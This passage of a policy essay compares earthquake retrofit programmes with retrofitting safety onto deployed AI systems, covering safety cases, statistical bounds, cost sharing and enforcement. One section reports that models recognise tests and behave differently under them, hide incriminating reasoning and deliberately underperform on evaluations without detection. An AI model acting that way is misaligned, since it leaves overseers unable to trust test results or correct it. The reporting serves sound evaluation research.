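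The safety case was supposed to find such hazards. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did most of the work between 2001 and 2004, and a ministry team completed it in 2005. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how much remained unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry team then rated H73 "Tolerable".

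The document also described an aircraft that didn't exist, as *MASSC Issue 3* recounts:

| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection near the duct | A detection and suppression system | Neither |
| Use of the duct | Only while starting the engines | Routine use throughout the flight |
| Insulation on the hot pipes | Enough to lower the surface temperature | Gaps, bare sections and worn material |
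| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Any crew member could have corrected the second row, and any mechanic could have corrected the fourth. But nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

On 2 September 2006, XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. A fire broke out in a compartment the crew couldn't reach, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run back to the duct. If so, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed, and probably no part had failed. Looking for broken parts would not have revealed this hazard, but crews had previously seen fuel escape from that valve and re-enter the fuselage.

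His central finding about the safety case was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recommended calling these documents "risk cases" and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. He also endorsed advice from Kelly and his colleague John McDermid, who think it is counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case that somebody should have written years ago. They advise looking for today's hazards and arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. The housing office can follow this advice by testing what its refusal threshold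 does now instead of inventing a reason for it.

The ministry's current guidance calls for a "safety appraisal" when equipment already in service has no safety case. Staff review the likely risks, the accident and defect records, and what users tell them, then check whether the existing precautions are adequate. This is a sensible procedure, but the ministry also expects most, and probably all, of the hazards to be known already, which is uncomfortably close to assuming the equipment is safe.

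### What a clean record can prove

Years of use without an accident are evidence of safety, and statistics can show how strong that evidence is. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

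(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean cases, the office could claim a rate below 3 in 10,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, it would need about 3 million clean cases, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 applications a year. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

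The formula works only if someone would notice every failure. An applicant whose medical need is missing from her summary may never learn why she is still waiting. If staff notice only one failure in ten, 10,000 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 3 failures in 1,000 cases, ten times higher than if staff noticed every failure. The office can't know what share of failures it notices without rechecking files that seemed fine.

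The cases also have to resemble those the system will handle in the future. If only 50 of the 10,000 applicants used wheelchairs, the bound for wheelchair users is about 6 percent, however low the overall figure is. Running the same 200 files fifty times does not provide 10,000 independent cases.

Updates weaken the argument from past use the most. In the earlier example, the system went through forty prompt edits and six model updates in two years, with an average of about 43 applications between changes. If the office restarts its count at each change, 43 applications without a failure support only an upper bound of about 7 percent on the failure rate. Restarting after a spelling correction would be excessive, but the office needs a reason to keep counting results from before a change. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly expects contractors who rely on past use to show that the data applies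 to the updated system.

For the same reasons, the Nimrod's 30 years were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half that time, the air force had begun flying the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s, and the record included fuel leaks, which were a warning. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the review's point that, judged by past incidents alone, the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could both have passed as safe the day before their disasters.

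A clean record is most useful as evidence against failures that would be common and easy to see. If an office has sent 10,000 letters and nobody has complained of getting someone else's, its addresses are probably right.

### Rebuilding the evidence

An owner can still collect a good deal of evidence about an old AI system, starting with its logs. These may show how many applicants the office refused and how often caseworkers overruled the software, but they are less useful if nobody saved the summaries. Rerunning old applications partly makes up for missing summaries, though it tests the current pipeline rather than the one used for the original decisions.

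A stronger test would be to have clerks process new applications by hand for ten weeks while the pipeline handles the same files, as in a shadow run but with people in place of a second model. Two clerks may disagree about one file, though, so there may be no correct answer to compare with. Lee and colleagues note that AI safety cases often fall back on the claim that a system is "no worse than baseline". The claim is fair if the baseline was acceptable, but here the baseline is the clerks' work, which nobody ever certified either.

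Interviews help find connections, but they are a poor way to estimate error rates. The clerk can explain her script in ten minutes, but she can't say how often it copies a wrong fact. Outside auditors can choose their own files and aren't defending their own work, although they have to look at the system itself. Haddon-Cave cites a complaint from a British rail inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

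Lee and colleagues offer templates for turning such material into a safety case. The templates include patterns for systems whose models change and for tests without a correct answer, and they link claims to live measurements so that the case can change with the system. Their example, an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, shows that the templates are usable, but not that they make anyone safer. Kelly warned that organisations should worry when all their safety cases start to look the same, and a popular template could make them more alike.

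Old documents need checking before anyone reuses them. Many German organisations have long, outdated IT security documents that they will have to convert into a machine-readable format. In *Reverse Engineering Compliance*, Muth and Margraf (2026) had a language model list the systems and connections described in such a document, then used ordinary software to compare the list with a separately verified map of what the organisation actually had.

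A test of the method used a 69-page document for a sample company, with 20 errors of one kind planted at a time. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given the map's contents as a guide, the method found every invented system without a false alarm. It did less well on other errors, scoring 0.71 out of 1 for false connections, 0.60 for deleted systems and 0.25 for deleted connections. With Gemma 4, a smaller model, it missed 16 of the 20 deleted systems. In 12 of those cases, Gemma had listed the deleted system even though the document no longer mentioned it.

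Gemma's mistake resembles the one made with the Nimrod, whose paperwork included a fire suppression system because someone expected it to be there. Removing the guide also has a drawback, since Opus then scored only 0.09 for false connections. Muth and Margraf tested one sample company and did not repeat their runs, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere. The method also relies on the map being accurate, and it can't find anything missing from both the map and the document, as the clerk's script would have been before the housing office made its inventory.

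### When a model recognises a test

Tests of language models have a further weakness, because a model may behave differently when the input looks like a test. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task itself. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports remarks about being tested in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks.)

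OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. According to Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo said that because Astra recognised tests more often, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

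It isn't clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, and arose in half the hazardous episodes, the test would show a rate of about 32 percent when the rate in real use was 39. But the difference might have another cause, since an obvious hazard could make a scene look like a test and also make the danger easier to avoid. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

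Counting a model's written remarks about being tested also misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't write that down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that system cards typically report only written recognition. It cites one study in which adding or removing the remarks barely changed models' answers, and another in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. A lack of such remarks from Astra is especially hard to interpret, because OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating information into its written reasoning than its predecessor did, and that it can deliberately underperform on tests without being caught.

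More tests don't solve this problem, because the 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are representative of ordinary use, and they aren't if the model treats tests differently. The housing office can partly solve it by checking real work afterwards. If a caseworker picks finished cases at random, the summariser can't have adjusted its behaviour for the ones she picks. Replayed applications are the next best option, provided that they look like new ones. Invented applicants with names like "Test Person 7" are the worst option, because they are easy to recognise as tests. The 2019 scoring model doesn't raise this concern, because it only turns the entries on a form into a number.

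### A safety case for the housing office

Once the office has added the hold on refusals, its top claim could be: "Until the next review in six months, we have under control the risk that this pipeline wrongly refuses or delays housing, for up to 1,000 applications a year, in the languages we have tested, with the present models and prompts." Three sub-claims would have to support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Status |
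|---|---|---|
| The system sends no refusal without a caseworker's recorded approval | The code for the rule, failed attempts to get round it, and the mail log | Supported |
| Caseworkers catch at least nine in ten wrong refusals | Known errors that a manager mixes in with real cases | Supported if they catch all of the first 30 |
| No applicant loses priority because a summary omitted a medical need | 50 files a year from the bottom of the waiting list | **Cannot be supported** |

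The office could prove part of the first sub-claim. It could test the second by planting errors for caseworkers to catch. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 catches without a miss would put the miss rate below about 10 percent. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will make caseworkers look better at catching errors than they are.

The third fails because it is a claim that something never happens. Even if all 50 files are clean, the office can only conclude that fewer than about 6 percent of applicants near the bottom of the list are there because of an omission. A single update from the supplier would weaken even that conclusion.

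The office can't make its top claim without the third sub-claim. It could limit the top claim to controlling wrong refusals, but then it should tell applicants and its regulator that the risk of delay is unresolved. The better choice is to have clerks enter medical needs from the original papers, so that this part of the form no longer depends on the summary. This would take about 170 hours a year, at ten minutes an application. The office would then need evidence of the clerks' accuracy, which it could get by having a second clerk reread a sample.

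Until that change is in place, the entry for the third sub-claim should read "open", with a manager's name and a date beside it. The clerk who wrote the script should also read the whole safety case before anyone signs it. The 2019 project papers describe clerks filling in the scoring form by hand, but they stopped doing that in 2023. She is the most likely to notice if someone has copied the old description into the new document.

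## Who pays

The housing office's safety case calls for 170 hours of clerks' time a year, so that an applicant's medical needs no longer depend on a summary. The office would pay for those hours, but applicants would get nearly all the benefit. Owners of weak buildings are in much the same position, and their objections to the cost have stopped or delayed many retrofit laws.

Filippova and colleagues report that Seattle passed ordinances requiring retrofits in the 1970s without offering owners any money, and had repealed them by 1978 because the work cost too much. According to BD+C's *Los Angeles officials struggle to deal with needed seismic retrofits* (2014), the Los Angeles council decided against a retrofit mandate in about 1998 because of the cost and the risk of losing 20,000 apartment buildings. The city did not order soft-story retrofits until 2015.

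### What the owner gets back

A building owner pays for an earthquake retrofit now and gets the money back only if an earthquake strikes later. Even then, much of the benefit goes to tenants and passers-by who escape injury. The City of Seattle cites an analysis that put the total return on retrofitting its brick buildings at $7.60 for every $100 spent, of which owners receive $3.30.

If these figures are right, the retrofits aren't worth their cost even to the public, but the figures may well be too low. Goettel (2014), in *Technical Review Comments on the Seattle Unreinforced Masonry Retrofit Policy*, called a similar estimate of $4.20 per $100 for the cheaper Bolts Plus method "extraordinarily low and well below the range of credible results". But even if the true return were ten times the city's figure, an owner who received the same share of it would get back only $33 of every $100 spent.

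Owners also find it hard to borrow for work that brings in no income. In the Los Angeles concrete programme, retrofitting an average seven-story building costs between $2.1 million and $6.8 million, and banks are reluctant to lend because strengthened buildings don't earn noticeably higher rents.

### The brick buildings of Los Angeles

Before Los Angeles passed its 1981 ordinance, estimates of the cost of strengthening brick buildings varied widely. The chair of the city's apartment owners' association suggested that strengthening a building would cost 80 percent as much as replacing it, while a 1980 study for the city put the average at 15 to 21 percent. For a building that would cost $1 million to replace, those estimates come to $800,000 and about $180,000. At the higher price, many owners would sensibly demolish.

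Structural engineers helped ease the council's doubts by testing retrofit techniques on three brick buildings that the city was about to demolish to widen a street. Once the work began, costs fell as builders gained experience. AI regulators will probably hear cost estimates that differ just as widely, and could narrow the gap by paying to retrofit a few real pipelines before they set a standard for everyone.

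Retrofitting and replacing the brick buildings eventually cost roughly $1.7 billion, or about $210,000 for each building that owners strengthened or demolished. Governments paid less than 10 percent of the total, and fewer than 80 buildings received any public help. The city had tried to set up a bond programme for owners, but the proposal didn't get enough votes.

In 1991, Long Beach issued bonds to finance building retrofits, and owners repaid the money alongside their property taxes. The debt was attached to the building, so it passed to the buyer if the owner sold. This is a good solution to one part of the problem, because an owner who expects to sell in five years has little reason to pay the full cost of a retrofit that will protect the building for fifty.

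### Passing the cost to tenants

Los Angeles lets owners of soft-story buildings pass half the cost of a retrofit on to tenants over 120 months, capped at $38 a month. Filippova and colleagues cite an average cost of about $11,000 per home. Half of that is $5,500, or about $46 a month, which is over the cap. At $38 a month, the owner would need just over 12 years to collect the $5,500, and the city allows extensions in such cases.

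According to Saiyed, Berkeley let owners of buildings with up to 12 homes pass the whole cost of a retrofit on to tenants in rent-controlled units over eight years, with a provision for tenants facing hardship. At $11,000 per home, that would add about $115 a month to the rent before interest. Berkeley expected retrofits to cost much less, around $50,000 per building, or about $43 a month per home in a 12-home building.

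Tenants could reasonably be charged, since they are the people most likely to be inside when the building collapses, but they didn't choose its design, and many can't afford to move. Saiyed cites a US government study in which homelessness rose by 9 percent for every $100 increase in median monthly rent. In KUOW's *Earthquake retrofits or affordable rent*, the head of Seattle's building department worried that a mandate would price people out of their homes, but added that an earthquake could destroy those homes anyway. Of the two Californian rules, the Los Angeles one seems fairer because it splits the cost under a low cap, though it leaves the owner to finance the work for a decade or more.

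### Why money alone does little

Governments have offered owners loans and grants on quite generous terms, often with disappointing results. Filippova and colleagues give the figures for San Francisco and Taiwan, and Saiyed gives those for Berkeley and Oakland:

| Programme | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, brick buildings, from 1992 | Loans from $350 million in authorised bonds | 17 loans, worth $10.4 million |
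| Berkeley, concrete buildings | Grants for up to 40 percent of the cost | 41 applications from 750 eligible buildings, of which 11 went ahead |
| Taiwan, private buildings with weak floors, from 2019 | Grants for up to 45 percent, with a limit of NT$4.5 million | 120 approved projects by January 2025, out of about 36,000 buildings at risk |
| Oakland, soft-story buildings, 2017 | Grants for 75 percent of the cost | About 200 applications from 1,400 buildings, and enough money for 37 |

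San Francisco lent only 3 percent of the money it had authorised for retrofit loans. The city offered 2.5 percent interest only to owners who agreed to keep their homes affordable, and charged 8.5 percent on other loans, close to the market rate. Private banks then began to offer competitive loans with fewer conditions. Because the city had also made retrofits compulsory, owners still strengthened 1,555 buildings by 2006, nearly all without a city loan.

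The other three programmes were voluntary. A 40 percent grant leaves the owner to pay 60 percent of the bill for work they aren't required to do. Oakland attracted more owners by paying three-quarters, but its $4.5 million covered only 37 buildings. At that rate, paying for all 1,400 would have cost about $170 million. Italy offers tax deductions of up to 85 percent, but bureaucracy and low public awareness have limited the response. Across California, financial incentives raised the retrofit rate in voluntary programmes only from 14 to 20 percent.

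Grants can still make a mandate fairer. San José planned rebates that would cover the full rent increase for eligible low-income tenants and half the owner's costs in housing with legally restricted rents. But when a city makes a safety law depend on a grant, the law's start date depends on another government's budget. San José's council delayed the whole mandate when the federal money fell through. It also considered using money meant for new affordable housing, which would have helped one group of poor tenants at the expense of another.

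Some help costs a city less. In California, a retrofit doesn't raise a building's taxable value until the owner sells the building. Palo Alto let owners who retrofitted add floor space, which is valuable in an expensive city centre. Seattle lowered its permit and plan review fees for brick retrofits in January 2026, according to Building Connections' *Cutting Costs, Increasing Safety* (2026). Seattle could also let more owners sell their unused development rights to builders elsewhere. The city has 210 brick buildings with such rights to sell, but developers can choose cheaper incentives instead, according to Madison Park Times' *National Development Council completes unreinforced masonry retrofit funding report*.

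### The bill for an AI retrofit

The costs of making an AI system safer also fall on different people, and the person who pays first may not be the one who ends up paying:

| Cost | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The provider, or a deployer that built its own pipeline | Customers, through higher prices |
| Testing | The provider for the model, each deployer for its own pipeline | Taxpayers, if the deployer is a public body |
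| Computing for added safeguards | Whoever runs the safeguard | Customers, through higher prices or slower service |
| False refusals, when a safeguard blocks something harmless | The person whose request it blocks | The same person, unless staff notice |
| Downtime | The deployer, whose staff go back to manual work | People who wait longer for a decision |

The first three costs, such as the extra computing for Anthropic's classifiers, appear in somebody's accounts. The last two are easier to ignore because they don't. If a filter blocks an applicant's description of domestic abuse, she may then spend years waiting for a home, but the office's accounts won't show it. A regulator that counts only companies' compliance costs will therefore underestimate the harm from both clumsy and missing safeguards.

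The European Parliament and Council call the compliance burden "heavier than expected" in the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act. They don't give a figure, and a single average would be of little use to an office that built its own pipeline.

The housing office can estimate its own costs from its planned tasks. Reviewing refusals takes 100 hours a year and entering medical needs takes 170. At 20 minutes a file, reading 50 files from the bottom of the waiting list adds about 17 hours, and working out the right answers for the 200 old test applications adds another 67 in the first year. The total is about 350 hours, or €14,000 if an hour of staff time costs €40. This leaves out technicians, legal advice and most of the paperwork.

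About 90 of the office's 1,000 yearly applications go wrong at some stage. If the extra work prevented half of these errors, each would cost about €310 to prevent. That is a small sum compared with the harm of wrongly denying someone a home, but the office's budget would include only the €14,000 cost, not the benefit to applicants. Like the Seattle landlord, the office would pay for work that benefits other people, though a public body is supposed to care about those people.

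### Relief for smaller firms

Paperwork costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If documenting a system costs €50,000, that is 5 percent of sales for a provider that sells €1 million, but 0.05 percent for one that sells €100 million. The original AI Act made some allowances for small firms, and the 2026 regulation extends several of them to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

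Both groups can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept. They also get priority access to any EU-level "sandbox", a scheme in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can set up a simpler quality management system, which only the very smallest firms could do before.

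Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. For many breaches, the limit for a large company is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small mid-cap it is now whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

A job applicant wrongly rejected by a small firm's program loses just as much as one wrongly rejected by a large firm's. The regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring the same "degree of rigour" and level of protection from providers of every size. In principle, small firms do less paperwork but must meet the same safety standard. Paperwork is the right thing to reduce, although a shorter form may also give an inspector less to check.

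The relief is for companies, so the housing office probably gets none of it. The European Commission must give particular attention to local public authorities when it writes guidelines on the Act, but the guidelines don't provide money for clerks.

### One fix, many tests

A provider that improves a hosted model can give the improvement to every customer at almost no extra cost, whereas apartment blocks have to be strengthened one by one. At $80,000 to $160,000 each, retrofitting the 12,347 buildings in the Los Angeles soft-story programme would cost about $1 billion to $2 billion.

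But each customer still has to check that the new version works in its own pipeline. If the fix costs *F* and each of *N* customers spends *t* on testing, the total is *F* + *N* × *t*. Suppose the fix costs €2 million and each customer spends 67 hours on a first test, as the housing office would, at a cost of about €2,700:

| Customers | Cost of the fix per customer | Local testing per customer | Local testing in total |
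|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €20,000 | €2,700 | €270,000 |
| 1,000 | €2,000 | €2,700 | €2.7 million |
| 10,000 | €200 | €2,700 | €27 million |

When a model is widely used, local testing by deployers costs more in total than the fix itself. A law that makes the provider pay for the fix could therefore still leave deployers with most of the cost.

Later tests are much cheaper, because the office already knows the right answers for its 200 applications. If an update changes 12 outcomes, caseworkers can read those files in about four hours, at a cost of €160. But if the provider has 10,000 such customers, each update would cause €1.6 million of work that the provider neither pays for nor sees, so it has little reason to limit updates or explain what has changed.

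Deployers could also share the testing. If 50 housing offices used the same summariser and could do half of the first test together, each would pay about €1,400 instead of €2,700. Each office would still have to do the other half alone, because no other office has its clerk's script or refusal threshold.

### Five ways to share the bill

Lawmakers can start by placing a duty on the provider, who knows the model best and can spread the cost over all its customers. Under the 2026 regulation, if a customer turns a provider's product into a high-risk system, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not make this change, and many providers will probably add such a clause to their terms. Broader duties could lead providers to raise prices for everyone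 or stop selling to housing offices and hospitals.

Contracts can settle details that a general law can't, such as who pays for retesting after an update and how long the old version stays available. The regulation now requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, except for free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The agreement must set out the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply, but the parties negotiate the price themselves. An office with 20 applications a week has little power to bargain with a large software company, and the applicants have no say. Fifty offices buying together would have more bargaining power. Offices with older systems may also have to bargain without legal support until their exemption ends, since these duties exist to help someone meet the high-risk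 requirements.

Public grants make sense where the public gets most of the benefit and the deployer can't raise its prices, as with the housing office. But they share the weaknesses of retrofit grants: few deployers may apply, the money can disappear, and those that have already done the work get nothing. A government could reduce these problems by combining the grant with a deadline and paying part of it only after the office reports its test results. It would get more for its money by funding shared test files first, because every office could use them.

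An insured deployer pays a regular premium, and the insurer compensates people whom the system harms. Insurers could charge less for a tested pipeline, which would reward safety work every year instead of once. But they need records of past harm to set a fair premium, and the housing office doesn't know how many applicants it has wrongly refused. A fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week, so insurers might charge high premiums or refuse to cover such faults.

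A levy on providers' sales would avoid having to price each pipeline. It could pay for shared tests and compensate applicants when nobody can tell which component failed. But careful providers would pay at the same rate as careless ones unless the regulator could measure the difference. In the EU, providers already pay more directly for some work. When a high-risk system under the Commission's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, its provider pays the assessor.

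For the housing office, the fairest split would make the summariser's supplier pay to correct omissions that affect all its customers, and for retesting when it changes the model without notice. The city should pay for the caseworkers' checks and for testing the script and the threshold, because its own staff created those risks. Public housing applicants should pay none of this. A landlord can at least argue that tenants are paying for a safer home, but the applicants have little money and no other office to apply to.

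## Enforcement, and how compliance fails

A building owner who ignores a retrofit order saves the cost of the work and may face no consequences for decades. The hypothetical housing office could save €14,000 a year by leaving its pipeline unchanged. Somebody therefore has to check who has done the work and penalize those who refuse. California let each city and county decide how hard to push owners to comply, and the results varied widely.

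### What happened under California's 1986 law

The law that made 365 local governments list their unreinforced masonry buildings also told them to set up a programme to reduce the danger, but left the type of programme to them. Most ordered owners to strengthen. Under a voluntary programme, owners had to have the building evaluated and write a public letter saying when they intended to retrofit, but they didn't have to do the work. Other governments only wrote to tell owners that buildings of this type had performed poorly in earthquakes. The California Seismic Safety Commission compared the results in 2006, about 16 years after most programmes began:

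| Programme | Cities and counties | Buildings | Strengthened | Demolished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 134 | 19,043 | 70% | 17% | 87% |
| Voluntary | 39 | 1,269 | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Notification only | 46 | 1,487 | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Other | 41 | 3,737 | 15% | 11% | 26% |
| None | 23 | 409 | 4% | 27% | 31% |

Places with no programme reached 31 percent, more than twice the rate of places that sent letters. The letters probably didn't make owners do less, because nearly all of the 31 percent is demolition, and owners demolish old buildings for many reasons besides earthquakes. The share of buildings that owners strengthened is a better measure of what the programmes achieved, and it was slightly higher in places that sent letters than in places with no programme.

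Mandates probably account for much of the gap between 87 percent under mandatory programmes and 24 percent under voluntary ones, but not all of it, because cities chose their own programmes. Filippova and colleagues observe that mandates worked well in large cities, where the property market already gave owners reasons to retrofit. Los Angeles alone had 8,079 of the buildings under mandates, and nearly all of their owners complied. Without those buildings, the mandatory rate falls to about 77 percent, which is still more than three times the voluntary rate.

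Financial incentives raised retrofit rates much less than mandates did, adding only about six percentage points in voluntary programmes. But a mandate doesn't guarantee results. Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, had a mandatory programme for 37 buildings, yet the commission's figures show no completed retrofits and no progress on 33 of them. Avalon, which also had a mandate, had dealt with two of its 19 buildings.

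Palo Alto did well without requiring owners to strengthen their buildings. Its 1986 ordinance made the owners of 89 buildings commission an engineer's report, tell occupants that the report existed, and write to the city with their plans. By 2014, they had strengthened 40 of the buildings and demolished 21, or 69 percent in total. This took 28 years even though the city could reward owners with valuable extra floor space. An AI regulator would struggle to find an equally valuable reward for the housing office.

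### Demolition in Long Beach

In Long Beach, an owner who missed the deadline under the 1976 ordinance had to demolish the building, or the city would demolish it and bill the owner. The city carried out this threat. By the end of the 1980s, the owners of all the buildings in the two most dangerous grades had complied, without financial help. Filippova and colleagues credit the city's strict enforcement, and add that officials and residents already understood the danger after decades of earthquake programmes.

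Owners and the city demolished 370 buildings, nearly 40 percent of the stock and the highest share in any of California's brick programmes. These losses raised concerns about the city's historic character. Demolition also removes the homes and shops inside, so a city that relies on it to protect people also displaces some of them.

Berkeley also enforced its deadlines closely, but owners demolished only one building. The city gave owners in hardship up to three extensions of six months each. By January 2025, only three of its nearly 600 brick buildings were still on the list. Berkeley started later than Long Beach, when engineers had cheaper methods. The comparison therefore isn't entirely fair, but it does suggest that a city can be strict about dates without losing a large part of its centre to demolition.

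The last few owners are often the hardest to bring into compliance. Pasadena started working with owners in 1993 and cut its list from nearly 800 buildings to 38, of which 30 were still occupied and below standard. It then ordered those owners to comply by August 2007 or vacate. Staff also recommended refunding a construction tax to owners who got a permit before the deadline. An order to vacate is less drastic than demolition because the city can lift it once the owner does the work.

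### A sign at the door

A California law required the owners of unreinforced masonry buildings to post a sign at the main entrance warning that people might not be safe there in an earthquake. A sign costs almost nothing compared with a retrofit, but no government agency was responsible for enforcing the law, and in 1995 only about 2 percent of the buildings had one. Owners probably worried more about frightening away tenants than about breaking the law.

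By 2004, local governments had reported only 276 signs. New rules that year introduced penalties and allowed civil action against owners who didn't post one. Two years later, the count was 758. Owners had still not strengthened or demolished 7,801 buildings, so even if only those buildings needed signs, fewer than one in ten had one.

Berkeley did much better. Its own ordinance required a sign until the owner finished the retrofit, and the city mailed owners adhesive signs. In 2006 it reported 37 signs, when fewer than 50 of its buildings still needed work. The city had a short, accurate list and staff who contacted each owner, and this seems to have mattered more than the new state penalties.

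### Los Angeles's concrete buildings

Los Angeles gives owners of non-ductile concrete buildings much more time to comply than it gives other owners. SGH's *Los Angeles Non-Ductile Concrete Ordinance Requirements* (2025) lists the deadlines, all counted from the city's order. Within three years, the owner's engineer or architect must file a checklist, which the building department uses to decide whether the ordinance applies. Within ten years, the owner must submit either a structural analysis showing that the building is strong enough, plans for a retrofit, proof of an earlier retrofit, or plans to demolish. The owner has 25 years to finish the work.

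According to Filippova and colleagues' 2025 review, owners had fully retrofitted 6 percent of these buildings. No owner has to finish before 2040, so this isn't a failure yet. The review also found that the programme has no explicit penalty for missing the final date, which is more worrying. Some owners may therefore be waiting to see what happens to those who do nothing.

Waiting makes sense for an owner facing a bill of several million dollars. If the city later extends the deadline or imposes only a small fine, the owners who borrowed early will have paid for work they did not have to do. A negligent owner may have to compensate victims even before the deadline, but only if an earthquake injures someone. The city could resolve this uncertainty now by announcing the penalty, as it did for soft-story buildings.

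### The federal deadline of April 2026

Vought's 2025 memo gave US federal agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to bring their high-impact AI up to its minimum safety practices, obtain a waiver, or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver for a particular system if meeting a requirement would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The agency must then report the waiver publicly.

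For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Labor Department said it had complied and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Its new inventory listed just one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps review breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them from the requirements.

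In its April inventory, the Energy Department no longer classed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change for an AI system for managing records. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails probably isn't the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But they also removed the duty to comply just as it took effect.

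Other agencies' statements didn't match their inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails in place. But according to its inventory, staff were still developing the monitoring procedures and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory contained no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that law enforcement agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept this as an excuse, because officials had known the deadline for a year. Quinn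 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had really had two years to prepare.

Agencies have hardly used waivers so far. FedScoop describes one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the Energy Department also classes the tool as not high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver. Anex-Ries expects more waivers. For now, relabelling a system as not high-impact is probably an easier way to avoid the requirements, because an agency that asks for a waiver has to admit that a high-impact system doesn't meet them.

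The basic weakness is that each agency decides whether the rule covers a system, whether the system complies, and whether to excuse it. Los Angeles doesn't let building owners make any of these decisions alone. Public inventories help a little, since they let reporters compare NASA's statement with its inventory entry. But Brookings found gaps in most of the high-impact entries, which leave little to compare.

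### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for unequal results by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. These testing and disclosure requirements apply to tools already in use as well as new ones, but the law doesn't require anyone to change the software.

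An auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 35 / 50, or 0.7. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited its use.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Nobody can say how many of the rest broke the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covered, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered.

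The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. If a manager says that the tool's score counts for 49 percent of the decision and the interview for 51 percent, the rules don't apply, and a job applicant has no way to check the claim. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

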